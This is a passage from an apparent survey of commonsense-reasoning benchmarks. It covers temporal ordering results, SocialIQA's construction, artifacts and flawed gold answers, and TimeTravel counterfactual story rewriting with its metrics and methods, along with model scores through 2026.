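The low figures in the first column are mostly due to formatting errors. Each model had to write a large grid of symbols, and the scoring program discarded any row with one symbol too many or too few. A less strict program raised GPT-6-Luna's share from 48% to 87%. The models are also inexpensive (the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars), so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

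DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, but it still got a quarter of its answered pairs wrong. Contradictions are easier to avoid here than in TRACIE's paired questions, because the model gives both directions in one reply and can fill in the second by reversing the first. Sakhawat and colleagues also used a program to find the closest contradiction-free version of each model's answers. As with Llama 3 8B, making the answers consistent did little to improve accuracy, which changed by at most 2.5 points on the answered pairs.

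The start and end points of two events can be compared in four ways. Models most often misjudged whether the first event ends before the second starts, which is the comparison TRACIE's "ends" items test. This comparison was wrong in 68% to 74% of the errors. Some of the gold answers for events that directly follow one another are doubtful, but these make up only about 4% of pairs and probably explain little of this pattern. SymTime's designers had expected end times to be the difficult part, and they were still difficult for models six years later.

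The models also made mistakes on flashbacks. One passage mentions a job interview and only later says that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July", before the interview. DeepSeek got 91% to 92% of before-and-after pairs right when the story or the list of events in the prompt presented the earlier event first. When both presented the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71%.

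## SocialIQA: what people want, feel and do next

SocialIQA's questions cover why someone did something, how the people involved feel about it, and what they will want to do next. Each item has a context of one or two sentences, a question and three options. In one item, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator, which is awkward. The question is why Tracy did this, and the gold answer is "squeeze into the elevator". One distractor, "get very close to Austin", describes what happened without explaining it. The other is "get flirty with Austin". As with TRACIE's implicit events, a reader has to infer the answer because it isn't in the text.

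### From if-then relations to questions

SocialIQA's contexts and question types come from *ATOMIC*, a collection of inferences about everyday events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) took 24,313 short event phrases from stories, books and other sources and replaced the people in them with variables, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Online workers then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX probably wanted. Up to three workers answered each question, and each gave up to four likely answers. This produced 877,108 combinations of an event, a relation and an inference. Other workers checked a sample of the inferences and accepted 86.2% of them.

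ATOMIC has nine relations. Three concern only PersonX: the intent behind the action, what PersonX had to do first, and what the action suggests about PersonX's character. The other six cover what PersonX wants, feels and experiences afterwards, and the same three things for other people. SocialIQA merges each of these three pairs, which leaves six types of question.

| Question type | Example inference from ATOMIC | Share of SocialIQA |
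|---|---|---|
| Wants | After a compliment, Y wants to compliment X back | 29% |
| Reactions | After a compliment, Y feels flattered | 21% |
| Descriptions | Someone who pays a compliment is caring | 15% |
| Motivations | X paid the compliment to be nice | 12% |
| Needs | Before making Y's coffee, X has to put coffee in the filter | 23% together with effects |
| Effects | After a compliment, Y smiles | |

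A motivation is the aim behind the action in the context, while a want concerns what someone will try to do afterwards. "Why did Maya put the milk on?" would be a motivation question, and only about one item in eight is of that type. (The intention test in *EVEVAL* uses a subset of the want questions.)

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, turned ATOMIC's events into test items as follows:

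1. Workers rewrote an event such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" as a sentence with names: "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. Workers expanded the sentence into a context and adapted a ready-made question to it. They also wrote two correct answers and two wrong ones.
3. Workers answered a different question about the same context, which supplied two more wrong answers.
4. The researchers combined one correct answer, chosen at random, with the two wrong answers that followed least from it.
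5. Three workers answered each item, and five more checked the development and test items. The researchers dropped items without a majority answer.
6. A classifier that looked at style removed some of the easier development and test items, a light form of adversarial filtering.

The finished dataset has 37,588 items: 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing.

### Distractors that answer another question

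Step 3 is called question-switching. In the researchers' example, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared and made a huge mess, and the question is what she will want to do next.

| Question the worker answered | Answer | Role in the item |
|---|---|---|
| What will Alex want to do next? | Mop up | Gold answer |
| What did Alex need to do before this? | Have slippery hands | Possible distractor |
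| What did Alex need to do before this? | Get ready to eat | Possible distractor |

The method is meant to avoid style differences like those in the Story Cloze endings, because people write these distractors as correct answers to a different question. Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of the answers and found that question-switched distractors were much closer to the correct answers than deliberately wrong ones were. Question-switched distractors also stay on topic, since they describe the same scene.

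Still, a correct answer to one question can also be a reasonable answer to another. Alex has just lost her meal, so she might well want to get ready to eat once the floor is clean. A distractor's wording can also reveal which question the worker was answering. In another item, Kai buys something online with Will's computer and hands the computer back. The question is what Kai will want to do next, and one distractor is "wanted to save money on shipping". A model could reject it without the context because it is phrased as an answer to "why?".

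### Results in 2019

The researchers fine-tuned GPT and two sizes of BERT on the training items. They also tested the larger BERT on development-set items with part of the input removed.

| System | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| BERT-large | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| BERT-large without the context | 52.7% | |
| BERT-large without the question | 52.1% | |
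| BERT-large without either | 45.5% | |
| People | 86.9% | 84.4% |

The human scores come from 900 items in each set. BERT needed both the context and the question to reach its full score, as Sap and colleagues concluded from the partial-input tests, but it scored 45.5% with the answer options alone, about 12 points above chance. With the whole item, it scored about 33 points above chance, so it could get more than a third of that margin without the context or question. Question-switching and filtering had therefore not removed all the artifacts.

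BERT's errors often involved the wrong time or the wrong person. When Remy gave the concierge her details to check into a hotel, BERT predicted that she would next want to arrive at a hotel. When Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, it predicted that Alex would feel ashamed, which fits Aubrey better. Both answers suit the scene, so a model that mostly matches words by topic would tend to choose them.

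Questions about motivations were easier for BERT than questions about wants. The results for questions about effects are unclear, because the paper's text lists them among the harder types but a figure caption lists them among the easier ones.

Fine-tuning BERT on SocialIQA before COPA raised its average COPA score from 75.0% to 80.1%. Starting with SWAG instead raised it to only 76.2%. Some of what BERT learned from SocialIQA therefore carried over to another dataset, although part of the benefit may have come from practice with similar questions.

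### Doubtful gold answers

The 2024 study by Palta and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of answer options one at a time, including those for 125 SocialIQA items. In 28 of these items (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. The researchers often found that such items had ambiguous questions or options that did not fit the question. Both models and people were less accurate on items with this mismatch.

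| | Highest-rated option is not the gold answer | Highest-rated option is the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 53.8% | 84.1% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% |

Some of the human drop is inevitable, because the researchers selected the first group for its conflict with human ratings. More surprisingly, people still chose the gold answer 71.2% of the time. Comparing the options may have helped them work out what the question's writer had in mind, whereas people who rate one option at a time can't make that comparison. These figures are imprecise because the first group has only 28 items.

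Others had also noticed the problem. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) described SocialIQA as noisy, with "very ambiguous answers". Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, then checked all 1,954 development items. Two researchers reviewed each item, and a senior colleague supervised them. They found flaws in 576 items, or 29.5%:

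- 361 had semantic flaws, such as an action assigned to the wrong person, an impossible order of events, or a question too vague to have one best answer.
- 130 had pragmatic flaws, such as answers that no one would realistically give or that misjudge how people behave.
- 85 had structural flaws, such as duplicates, repeated options and broken grammar.

One published item has an odd gold answer. Remy is working late, trying to catch up on a big stack of papers, and the question is what he needs to do before this. The gold answer is "Needed to be behind". Remy could only catch up if he was behind, but being behind is not something a person needs to do.

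Mousavi and colleagues tested five models on the full set and on the 1,378 items without flaws. The last column below is estimated from the other two and could be off by about three points, because the published scores are whole percentages.

| Model | All items | Clean items | Flawed items (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
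| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Removing the flawed items raised every score by 7 to 12 points and reversed the order of the top two models. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers, did slightly better than GPT-4 on clean items but worse on flawed ones. On the full set, a stronger model can therefore lose points for disagreeing with poor gold answers.

The increase may be somewhat too large. Mousavi and colleagues used unexpected model answers as a guide to possible flaws, and if this affected which items they removed, the clean set would favour the models. The human score of 87%, which they say o1 beat with 92%, comes from a sample that included flawed items. In Palta and colleagues' study, people scored 94.4% on the items whose gold answers matched the ratings, so people would probably score higher than 87% on the clean set too.

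The audit covered two other tests of social reasoning. ToMi uses computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object, often while another character is away, and the model has to say where that character will look for it. FauxPas-EAI asks whether anyone in a story said something they should not have, and why. After the researchers corrected ToMi's labels and accepted vaguer but valid answers, such as the right room instead of the right container, GPT-4 rose from 70% to 85% and o1 from 76% to 86%. Removing four flawed stories from FauxPas-EAI changed no model's question-level score by more than two points. Errors in the data had therefore made models look much less capable than they were on SocialIQA and ToMi, but they explain little of the models' difficulty with social blunders.

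Mousavi and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five new versions of each clean SocialIQA item. Every model's score varied between versions. They take this as evidence that the models rely on particular wording rather than inference, but they checked only 15% of the new versions by hand. When two options are close in plausibility, a small change in wording can alter which is better, so some of the variation may come from the items rather than the models.

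### Did large models lack social intelligence?

In 2022, SocialIQA was central to an argument about the limits of language models. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, tested GPT-3 on the development set using likelihood scoring, with up to 35 worked examples in the prompt. Its best score was 55%, more than 30 points below people. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence, and offered three further observations in support:

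- GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main person in the context than on questions about others. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which suits Aubrey, instead of letting Aubrey know that she is appreciated.
- On ToMi, it answered 90–100% of factual questions correctly but at most 60% of questions about what a character believed.
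- The largest version of GPT-3 did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

They suggested that the training text was partly to blame. Besides having a reporting bias, books and articles usually follow one main character and give the model no chance to learn how a listener reacts. They therefore doubted that making models larger was the best way forward. But the evidence on size was mixed even then. Google's much larger PaLM had scored 73% on SocialIQA, and a fine-tuned model had reached 83% on the test set.

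Borchmann (2024) replied in *In Case You Missed It* that much of the gap came from the scoring, because the people had seen all three options together and GPT-3 had not. He tested newer models with and without showing them the options together.

| Model | Options scored separately | Options shown together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 50.3% | 60.1% | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.8% | 66.9% | 16.1 |
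| Llama 3 70B | 51.2% | 72.9% | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 52.2% | 70.0% | 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.3% | 70.0% | 11.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 56.2% | 78.6% | 22.4 |

The largest gain he reports is 24 points, and the best models came within about 5% of human performance. He therefore argues that a low score when options are scored separately is not evidence of poor social common sense. Results from the three Llama models support this. From the first model to the third, accuracy rose by less than one point when options were scored separately, but by almost 13 points when the model could see the options.

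The reply is less convincing as a defence of GPT-3, which Borchmann did not test. Mousavi and colleagues showed a GPT-3 model all three options, and it scored 56%, almost the same as in the 2022 study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different releases and prompts, and an early model may have had trouble answering in the required format. But on this evidence, showing the options made little difference for GPT-3, though it helped later models much more. Sap and colleagues seem to have been right that GPT-3 did poorly, but too pessimistic about what further training on text could achieve.

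The scoring format also does not obviously explain why GPT-3 did worse on questions about other people, since the researchers scored both kinds of question the same way. Borchmann does not break his results down by person, so it is unclear whether showing the model the answer options reduces that difference.

### Newer scores

The most recent large set of SocialIQA scores is in *Olmo 3*, which compares 24 base models in the joint-options format.

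| Base model | SocialIQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.6% |
| Seed 36B | 84.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% |

All but two of the 24 models scored between 76% and 87%, and the top score matches the human result on the development set. Model size makes little difference here, as Qwen3 8B scored within a percentage point of Llama 3.1 70B.

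Scores this high may partly reflect familiarity with SocialIQA's conventions. A model that got 95% of the clean items and 60% of the flawed ones right, slightly better than GPT-4 on both, would score about 85% overall. To score much higher, it would have to agree with more of the doubtful gold answers. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 86.6% as a base model, while the generally much stronger o1 scored 80% in Mousavi and colleagues' test. The prompts differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that SocialIQA's 33,410 training items are public and some developers may have trained on them or on similar questions.

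The leading models of 2026 are mostly tested on harder benchmarks. *ZenGen* (2026) reports results for 20 models on SoMBench, a social reasoning test with several question formats. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 69.4% and GPT-5.5 with 69.1%. However, the models averaged 94.5% on questions with a single correct option. Picking the best of a few listed answers, as SocialIQA requires, is now the easy part of such tests. Scores varied most on open-ended questions, where models write their own analysis, but these questions also test how well models explain themselves.

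### Typical motives and particular people

A model can do well on SocialIQA by knowing what people usually want in a situation. ATOMIC's workers wrote likely inferences about PersonX, who could be anyone, and the names in SocialIQA add no information about character. The contexts average only 14 tokens, which leaves little room for a person's history. In one item, Sydney wakes up ready to start the day and gets dressed. The gold answer to what Sydney will want to do next is "go to work", and one distractor is "go to the pool". Nothing in the context rules out the pool, so the item tests knowledge of what people typically do in the morning.

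Assuming a typical motive is sensible when nothing else is known, as people do with strangers, but it fails when someone has unusual reasons. Suppose the story about Maya had mentioned earlier that she can't stand cocoa and that her nephew is coming to stay. The best explanation for the pan of milk would then be that she is making a drink for him rather than for herself. To test whether a model uses such details, an evaluator could write two stories with the same action and the same options but different histories, so that each option is right once. A model that always chose the typical motive would get one of the two wrong. Balanced COPA's mirrored premises work in a similar way.

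SocialIQA does test whether a model can keep people's roles apart, which is one part of following particular people. For example, a model has to know that Aubrey did the babysitting and Tracey received the help. BERT and GPT-3 often confused the two roles, so these items can reveal a real weakness. o1 scored 92% on the clean items, so it cannot have made this mistake very often. But a model that keeps two people apart within a sentence can still lose track of what each of them knows over a longer story.

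In 2022, Sap and colleagues similarly called the abilities that SocialIQA and ToMi test "necessary but not sufficient" for theory of mind. ToMi comes closer to testing a particular character's point of view, because the right answer depends on what that character saw. On the corrected version of ToMi, o1 scored 86%, or 91% when it could also see the earlier questions about the story and its own answers. But the stories follow a fixed pattern, and a model could learn to track who was in the room without learning much about why people act as they do.

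*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models to see whether scores on SocialIQA and three other commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other social tasks. Models with higher scores tended to do better on questions about false beliefs, but the scores did not reliably predict how well models recognised emotions in a situation or understood indirect requests. A test of abstract algebra, logic and university mathematics also predicted the false-belief results, so the link may reflect general ability more than social skill. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant.

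They also tried SocialIQA without the items that Mousavi and colleagues had flagged. Models ranked in much the same order as on the original, and their scores were no better at predicting other results. Cleaning the data therefore gives a fairer estimate of how often a model is right, but it does not make the questions test something new. A weakness of the study is that it scored the options separately, which hid most of the differences between Llama models in Borchmann's results. Some of the other tasks were also very small, with only 31 items for emotions. Showing models all the options together and using larger tests might reveal stronger links.

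*LUDIUS* (2026) tests models in everyday interactions between people and robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores. Results were strongest, averaging about 88%, on repairing misunderstandings, grasping implied meaning and handling ambiguous instructions. But every model was still worse at reasoning about what another person knows or believes than at recalling past information. SocialIQA could not have measured that gap, because its contexts are too short for anyone to miss an event that someone else saw.

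## TimeTravel: rewriting a story after one event is changed

In TimeTravel, a model reads a five-sentence story and a new version of its second sentence. It then rewrites the last three sentences to fit the new event, changing as little as possible. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, preferred this format to multiple choice because a model that only picks an answer can exploit artifacts in the data. They hoped that writing the consequences would require a model to work them out.

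### One story, sentence by sentence

The stories come from ROCStories, the collection behind the Story Cloze Test. One published item is about a father and some toy blocks.

| | Original | New version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alec's daughter wanted more blocks to play with. | Same | Fixed |
| 2 | Alec figured that blocks would develop her scientific mind. | Alec couldn't afford to buy new blocks for his daughter. | Changed in advance |
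| 3 | Alec bought blocks with letters on them. | Alec decided to make blocks with letters on them instead. | Must change |
| 4 | Alec's daughter made words with them rather than structures. | Alec's daughter made words with the blocks. | Could stay |
| 5 | Alec was happy to see his daughter developing her verbal ability. | Same | Should stay |

Only the third sentence conflicts with the new event, since Alec can't buy blocks he can't afford. The fourth would still make sense unchanged, but the editor dropped "rather than structures", perhaps because the contrast had no point once the story no longer mentioned Alec's hopes for her scientific mind.

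To do this well, a model has to recognize that the purchase affected how the blocks arrived but not what the girl did with them. Its edits must be small because it could always produce a consistent ending by dropping the story and starting another, without showing that it knows which events the change affects.

Other items need more editing. In one, Ana has her baby's ears pierced and puts in diamond studs. When the second sentence is changed to say that she dislikes the idea of piercing, all three later sentences have to change, and she uses tiny diamond stickers instead.

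### Collecting the new endings

Online workers first wrote the new second sentences. Each had to stay on the topic of the old one, fit the first sentence, and leave at least one of the last three sentences out of place. A different group then checked these sentences, rewrote any that broke the rules, and made the smallest edits that restored a coherent story.

TimeTravel contains 29,849 rewritten endings, of which 16,752 are for training. Each of the 1,871 test stories has four rewritten endings, so researchers can compare a model's answer with several human ones. The dataset also includes 80,115 new second sentences that have no rewritten ending.

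### The 2019 experiments

Qin and colleagues tested GPT and two sizes of GPT-2 in up to five training settings each, which gave 14 versions. In three settings, the model was given only the first sentence and the new second sentence. It had either no extra training, further training on ROCStories, or further training on both ROCStories and the new second sentences.

In the other two settings, the model also received the old story. In the "reconstruction" setting, it learned to reproduce the old ending with the second sentence hidden, and at test time the new second sentence replaced the hidden one. In the supervised setting, it trained on the 16,752 human rewrites.

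Two workers rated each of 100 endings per version on a three-point scale. They judged whether the ending fitted the first sentence, kept to the old plot and was consistent with the changed event. The table shows results for the larger GPT-2.

| Training | First sentence | Old plot | Changed event | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 60.2 |
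| ROCStories | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 | 4.1 | 24.1 | 62.2 |
| ROCStories and new sentences | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 4.0 | 24.4 | 64.3 |
| Reconstruction | 2.78 | 2.60 | 1.66 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| Supervised | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.1 |
| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 63.6 |

The first three versions' low ratings in the second column are unsurprising, because those versions had not seen the plot they were supposed to keep. More interestingly, the supervised model's endings were less consistent with the changed event than those of GPT-2 with no extra training. Human rewrites reuse much of the old ending, so a model trained on them can learn to copy without learning which parts need to change.

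One output shows how this goes wrong. In the original story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer game, apologises and plays the best game of his life. In the new version, he has taken up the guitar. The supervised model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised to "the other person" and played the best song of his life.

Qin and colleagues concluded that such models rely on frequent patterns in language without truly understanding causal chains. The copying supports this for models of that size, but it could also come from the training objective, which rewards every reproduced word equally.

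### Why copying scores well

The two copying models score higher than people on every automatic measure in the table. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore uses BERT to compare words by meaning.

Qin and colleagues checked these measures against human ratings of 800 endings, 300 by people and 500 by models. The table gives the correlations.

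| Measure | First sentence | Old plot | Changed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Endings with higher BLEU or ROUGE-L scores therefore tended to be rated slightly less consistent with the changed event. BERTScore correlated positively with the ratings, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of their variation.

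The story about Alec shows how this happens. Suppose a model copies the old ending unchanged, so that Alec buys the blocks right after the story says he can't afford them. The copy has 27 words, the recorded new ending has 28, and 22 of them match in order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × matching words / (words in answer + words in recorded ending) = 44 / 55 = 80%

Now suppose the model changes one word, from "bought" to "made". The story makes sense again, and the new third sentence means nearly the same as the recorded one. But the score is still 80%, all of it from copied words, because the recorded ending has "decided to make" at that point, which matches neither "bought" nor "made". BLEU also gives both answers the same score.

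### Searching for an ending that fits

*Back to the Future* (2020) introduced DeLorean, a method that needs no training on rewritten stories. GPT-2 cannot normally take account of text that comes later. DeLorean keeps the draft ending as a set of scores for every possible token at each position, which it can adjust before settling on words. It works as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads the first sentence and the new second sentence and drafts a continuation.
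2. A backward pass measures how improbable the draft's scores make the old ending, and shifts the scores towards it.
3. A forward pass has GPT-2 go through the draft from left to right and calculate which tokens would naturally follow the new event.
4. The method mixes the two sets of scores and samples an ending from the result.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, BERT rates how well each sampled ending follows the context and how well its sentences follow one another. The highest-rated ending is the answer.

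The adjustments in steps 2 and 4 are:

backward scores = current scores − step size × gradient of the loss

new scores = γ × forward scores + (1 − γ) × backward scores

The loss is the negative log-probability of the old ending's tokens, and GPT-2's parameters stay fixed. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the new event more influence.

In one successful case, Tara orders a shirt online instead of going to the mall. DeLorean replaced the part where she browses the stores with the shirt's delivery, and kept the last sentence, where she looks forward to wearing it.

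People gave DeLorean's endings an average of 1.66 for coherence and 1.54 for keeping edits small. Plain GPT-2 with the same BERT ranking scored 1.8 and 1.25. The reconstruction model from 2019 scored 1.23 for coherence and copied the old ending word for word in 84% of cases. DeLorean was the most balanced of these systems, but people still found the human ending more coherent in 61% of comparisons and DeLorean's in 10%.

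*Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EDUCAT, a system that starts from the old ending instead. It looks for words in that ending that were more probable after the old second sentence than after the new one, since these are most likely to conflict with the change. It then tries replacing, deleting or inserting single words, and tends to keep edits that make the text more fluent and a better fit for the new event.

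They also trained a classifier to judge whether an ending fits the changed event. They combined its score with BLEU in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| System | BLEU | Fit with the new event | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no extra training | 1.4 | 54.2 | 2.7 |
| Reconstruction | 76.4 | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| DeLorean | 23.9 | 51.4 | 32.6 |
| EDUCAT | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
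| People | 64.8 | 80.6 | 71.8 |

The combined score reveals copying, which scores well on BLEU alone. But the classifier does not measure coherence reliably. It scored DeLorean well above EDUCAT, while human raters found EDUCAT more coherent in 45% of comparisons and DeLorean more coherent in 23%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds mainly to the changed sentence and misses endings that stray from the rest of the story.

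They also found a positive correlation of 0.26 between BLEU and human ratings of coherence, whereas Qin and colleagues had found a negative correlation between BLEU and ratings of how well endings fit the changed event. The two studies asked raters somewhat different questions, but the choice of systems probably explains more of the difference. The 2019 sample included two models that copied heavily. Without such models, a high BLEU score is more likely to mean that an ending resembles good human work.

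### Training a model to move away from the old ending

Ordinary training makes each word of the recorded ending more probable, so the few words that carry the change have little influence. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, propose a training objective meant to correct this. They begin with a score that subtracts closeness to the old ending:

delta = closeness to the new ending − closeness to the old ending

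adjusted score = closeness to the new ending + delta

With ROUGE-L measuring closeness, the unchanged copy of Alec's story has a delta of 80 − 100 = −20 and an adjusted score of 60. The version with "made" has a delta of 80 − 96 = −16 and an adjusted score of 64, so the sensible answer now scores slightly higher. Delta alone would be a poor guide, because an unrelated ending could have a delta close to zero, which is better than either.

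For training, Girard and Piccardi measure closeness with BARTScore, the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to one text given another. Choosing a single word would prevent them from calculating how to adjust the model being trained, so they give the separate model an average of the numerical representations of all possible words, weighted by the trained model's probabilities.

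They fine-tuned BART, a 406-million-parameter model, and compared it with two much larger models that were not fine-tuned on the task. The table gives ROUGE-L results, with delta calculated from the other two columns.

| System | Closeness to the new ending | Delta | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary training | 60.9 | −15.6 | 45.3 |
| BART, trained on closeness | 61.5 | −15.4 | 46.1 |
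| BART, trained on delta | 60.6 | −14.4 | 46.2 |
| BART, trained on the adjusted score | 61.2 | −15.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o, no example | 46.9 | −8.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, one similar example | 50.7 | −6.8 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, no example | 22.2 | −0.8 | 21.4 |

The new objective beats ordinary training by less than a point on either score. Girard and Piccardi's statistical test suggests that the gain is real, but every system's endings are still closer to the old ending than to the new one. The main results also leave out the most useful comparison, an unchanged copy of the old ending. In a separate test, the ordinarily trained BART's closeness fell to about 25 when it was not given the old ending, which gives some idea of how much the old text contributes.

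The large models' lower scores don't mean that they understood the stories less well, since they tend to add details and use their own words. In one item, Julie watches a soccer game from the stands instead of playing. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote that the team scored while Julie cheered, and its ending got a ROUGE-L of 58. With a similar example, it wrote that Ashley passed "her" the ball, apparently meaning Julie in the stands, and that the game ended in a tie. That ending scored 67, higher than any of the sensible ones.

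### Using a model as the judge

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) use ratings from Gemini 3 Flash instead of overlap as the main measure. The model gives each story three ratings from 1 to 3, for whether it is free of contradictions (logical), whether its events connect (rational), and whether it is as complete a story as the original. The lowest rating is the overall score, so high ratings on the other two criteria can't make up for a contradiction.

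The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the human rewrites and another with reinforcement learning. For the second, a smaller judge model rewarded endings with more of the recognisable stages of a story, such as a disruption and an attempt to deal with it.

| Version of Llama | Logical | Rational | Complete | Lowest rating | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 34.0 |
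| Trained on human rewrites | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 2.26 | 81.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 | 8.7 |
| People | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.81 | |

BLEU and the judge ranked the two trained versions in opposite order. In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and in the new second sentence her plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The version trained on human rewrites copied the old ending, in which the travellers visit museums and go shopping, while the other described the discovery of the wreckage. Training on the human rewrites still led to copying, seven years after the first experiments and with a far stronger model.

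The judge also has a limitation, because none of its three questions covers whether the edits are small. The ending about the wreckage got full marks although it keeps almost nothing of the original. A person who rewrote the same story reused more of it, writing that Kimmy "had just wanted to see the museums" and that her parents spent a lot of time planning her funeral. The reinforcement learning result is therefore good evidence that the stories became more coherent, but weak evidence that the model can tell which parts of a story should stay.

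The judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Its average correlation with the median human rating was 0.44, while a typical human rater's correlation with the other two was 0.40. Agreement was only moderate, and it was lowest on whether a story was logical. In a separate blind comparison on 50 stories, one of the paper's authors preferred the reinforcement learning version 72% of the time.

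Liu and colleagues also report that the judge's overall score has an average correlation of 0.30 with the three ratings from 2019, compared with 0.17 for BERTScore. But ROUGE-L averages 0.31 in the 2019 figures, because its strong correlation with the rating for the old plot makes up for its negative correlation with the rating for the changed event. Averaging the three ratings therefore hides the failure of overlap measures on the question about the changed event.

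### Counterfactual questions with listed answers

CRASS, which Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published in 2021, avoids these scoring problems by using multiple choice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, use its 274 items and give this example:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Event | A woman opens a treasure chest. |
| Question | What would have happened if she had not opened it? |
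| Gold answer | The treasure chest would have remained closed. |
| Distractors | The treasure chest would have been open; That is not possible; I don't know |

Scoring is simple, but the reasoning is also simple because the answer follows almost directly from what "open" means. A model also doesn't have to decide which later events would stay the same. For example, a similar question about Alec might ask what he would do if he couldn't afford blocks. A model could correctly choose "make some" without considering whether his daughter would still spell words with them.

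Yang and colleagues removed the answer options, gave models the relevant causes and the links between them, and had them state the outcome. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with the recorded outcome, GPT-5 scored 88.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.2 and Llama 4 Scout 63.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble following causal chains even when given the causal structure. On an item as easy as the treasure chest, though, models could have lost some points for wording the outcome differently.

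### Premises that conflict with what usually happens

The changed events in TimeTravel are mostly as ordinary as the ones they replace, so a model can often rely on what usually happens. For example, many parents can't afford new toys. A harder test gives the model a premise that contradicts its knowledge and checks whether it still follows the premise.

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models information about an event, then asked whether that event causes another. When the information matched common knowledge (excessive rain causes flooding), GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right 90% to 100% of the time. When it was new but not impossible (rain makes Timmy eat his vegetables), accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to around 50%, the chance level.

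Some of the gold answers behind the last result are debatable, so it may be less dramatic than it looks. One example asks whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti, given the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand. The expected reasoning is that more desert means more cacti. But the premise doesn't change the fact that too much water is bad for a cactus, so "no" is a reasonable answer even under the premise.

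Formal logic avoids this ambiguity, because a conclusion either follows from the premises or does not. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six sets of logic problems and told them to use only the premises. Average accuracy was 72% when the content matched common knowledge and 58% when it contradicted common knowledge, for example by treating all cats as Siamese.

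The gap was small for simple "if A, then B" arguments but exceeded 30 points for some forms with negation. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen it. People also tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. The gap halved to 7 points when the model stated whether a conclusion was believable before reasoning about it. This suggests that the models could often do the logic but failed to set their knowledge aside.

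Newer models have similar trouble when a familiar situation contains an unusual detail. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about getting to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk is wrong because the person needs the car there. Models averaged 40% on questions with hidden physical constraints like this. Models surely have the information that a car wash requires a car, so the difficulty is in using it when a common pattern suggests a different answer.

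*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same kind of error with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and switching doors improves the odds. In a variant where switching is the wrong choice, several models still recommended it.

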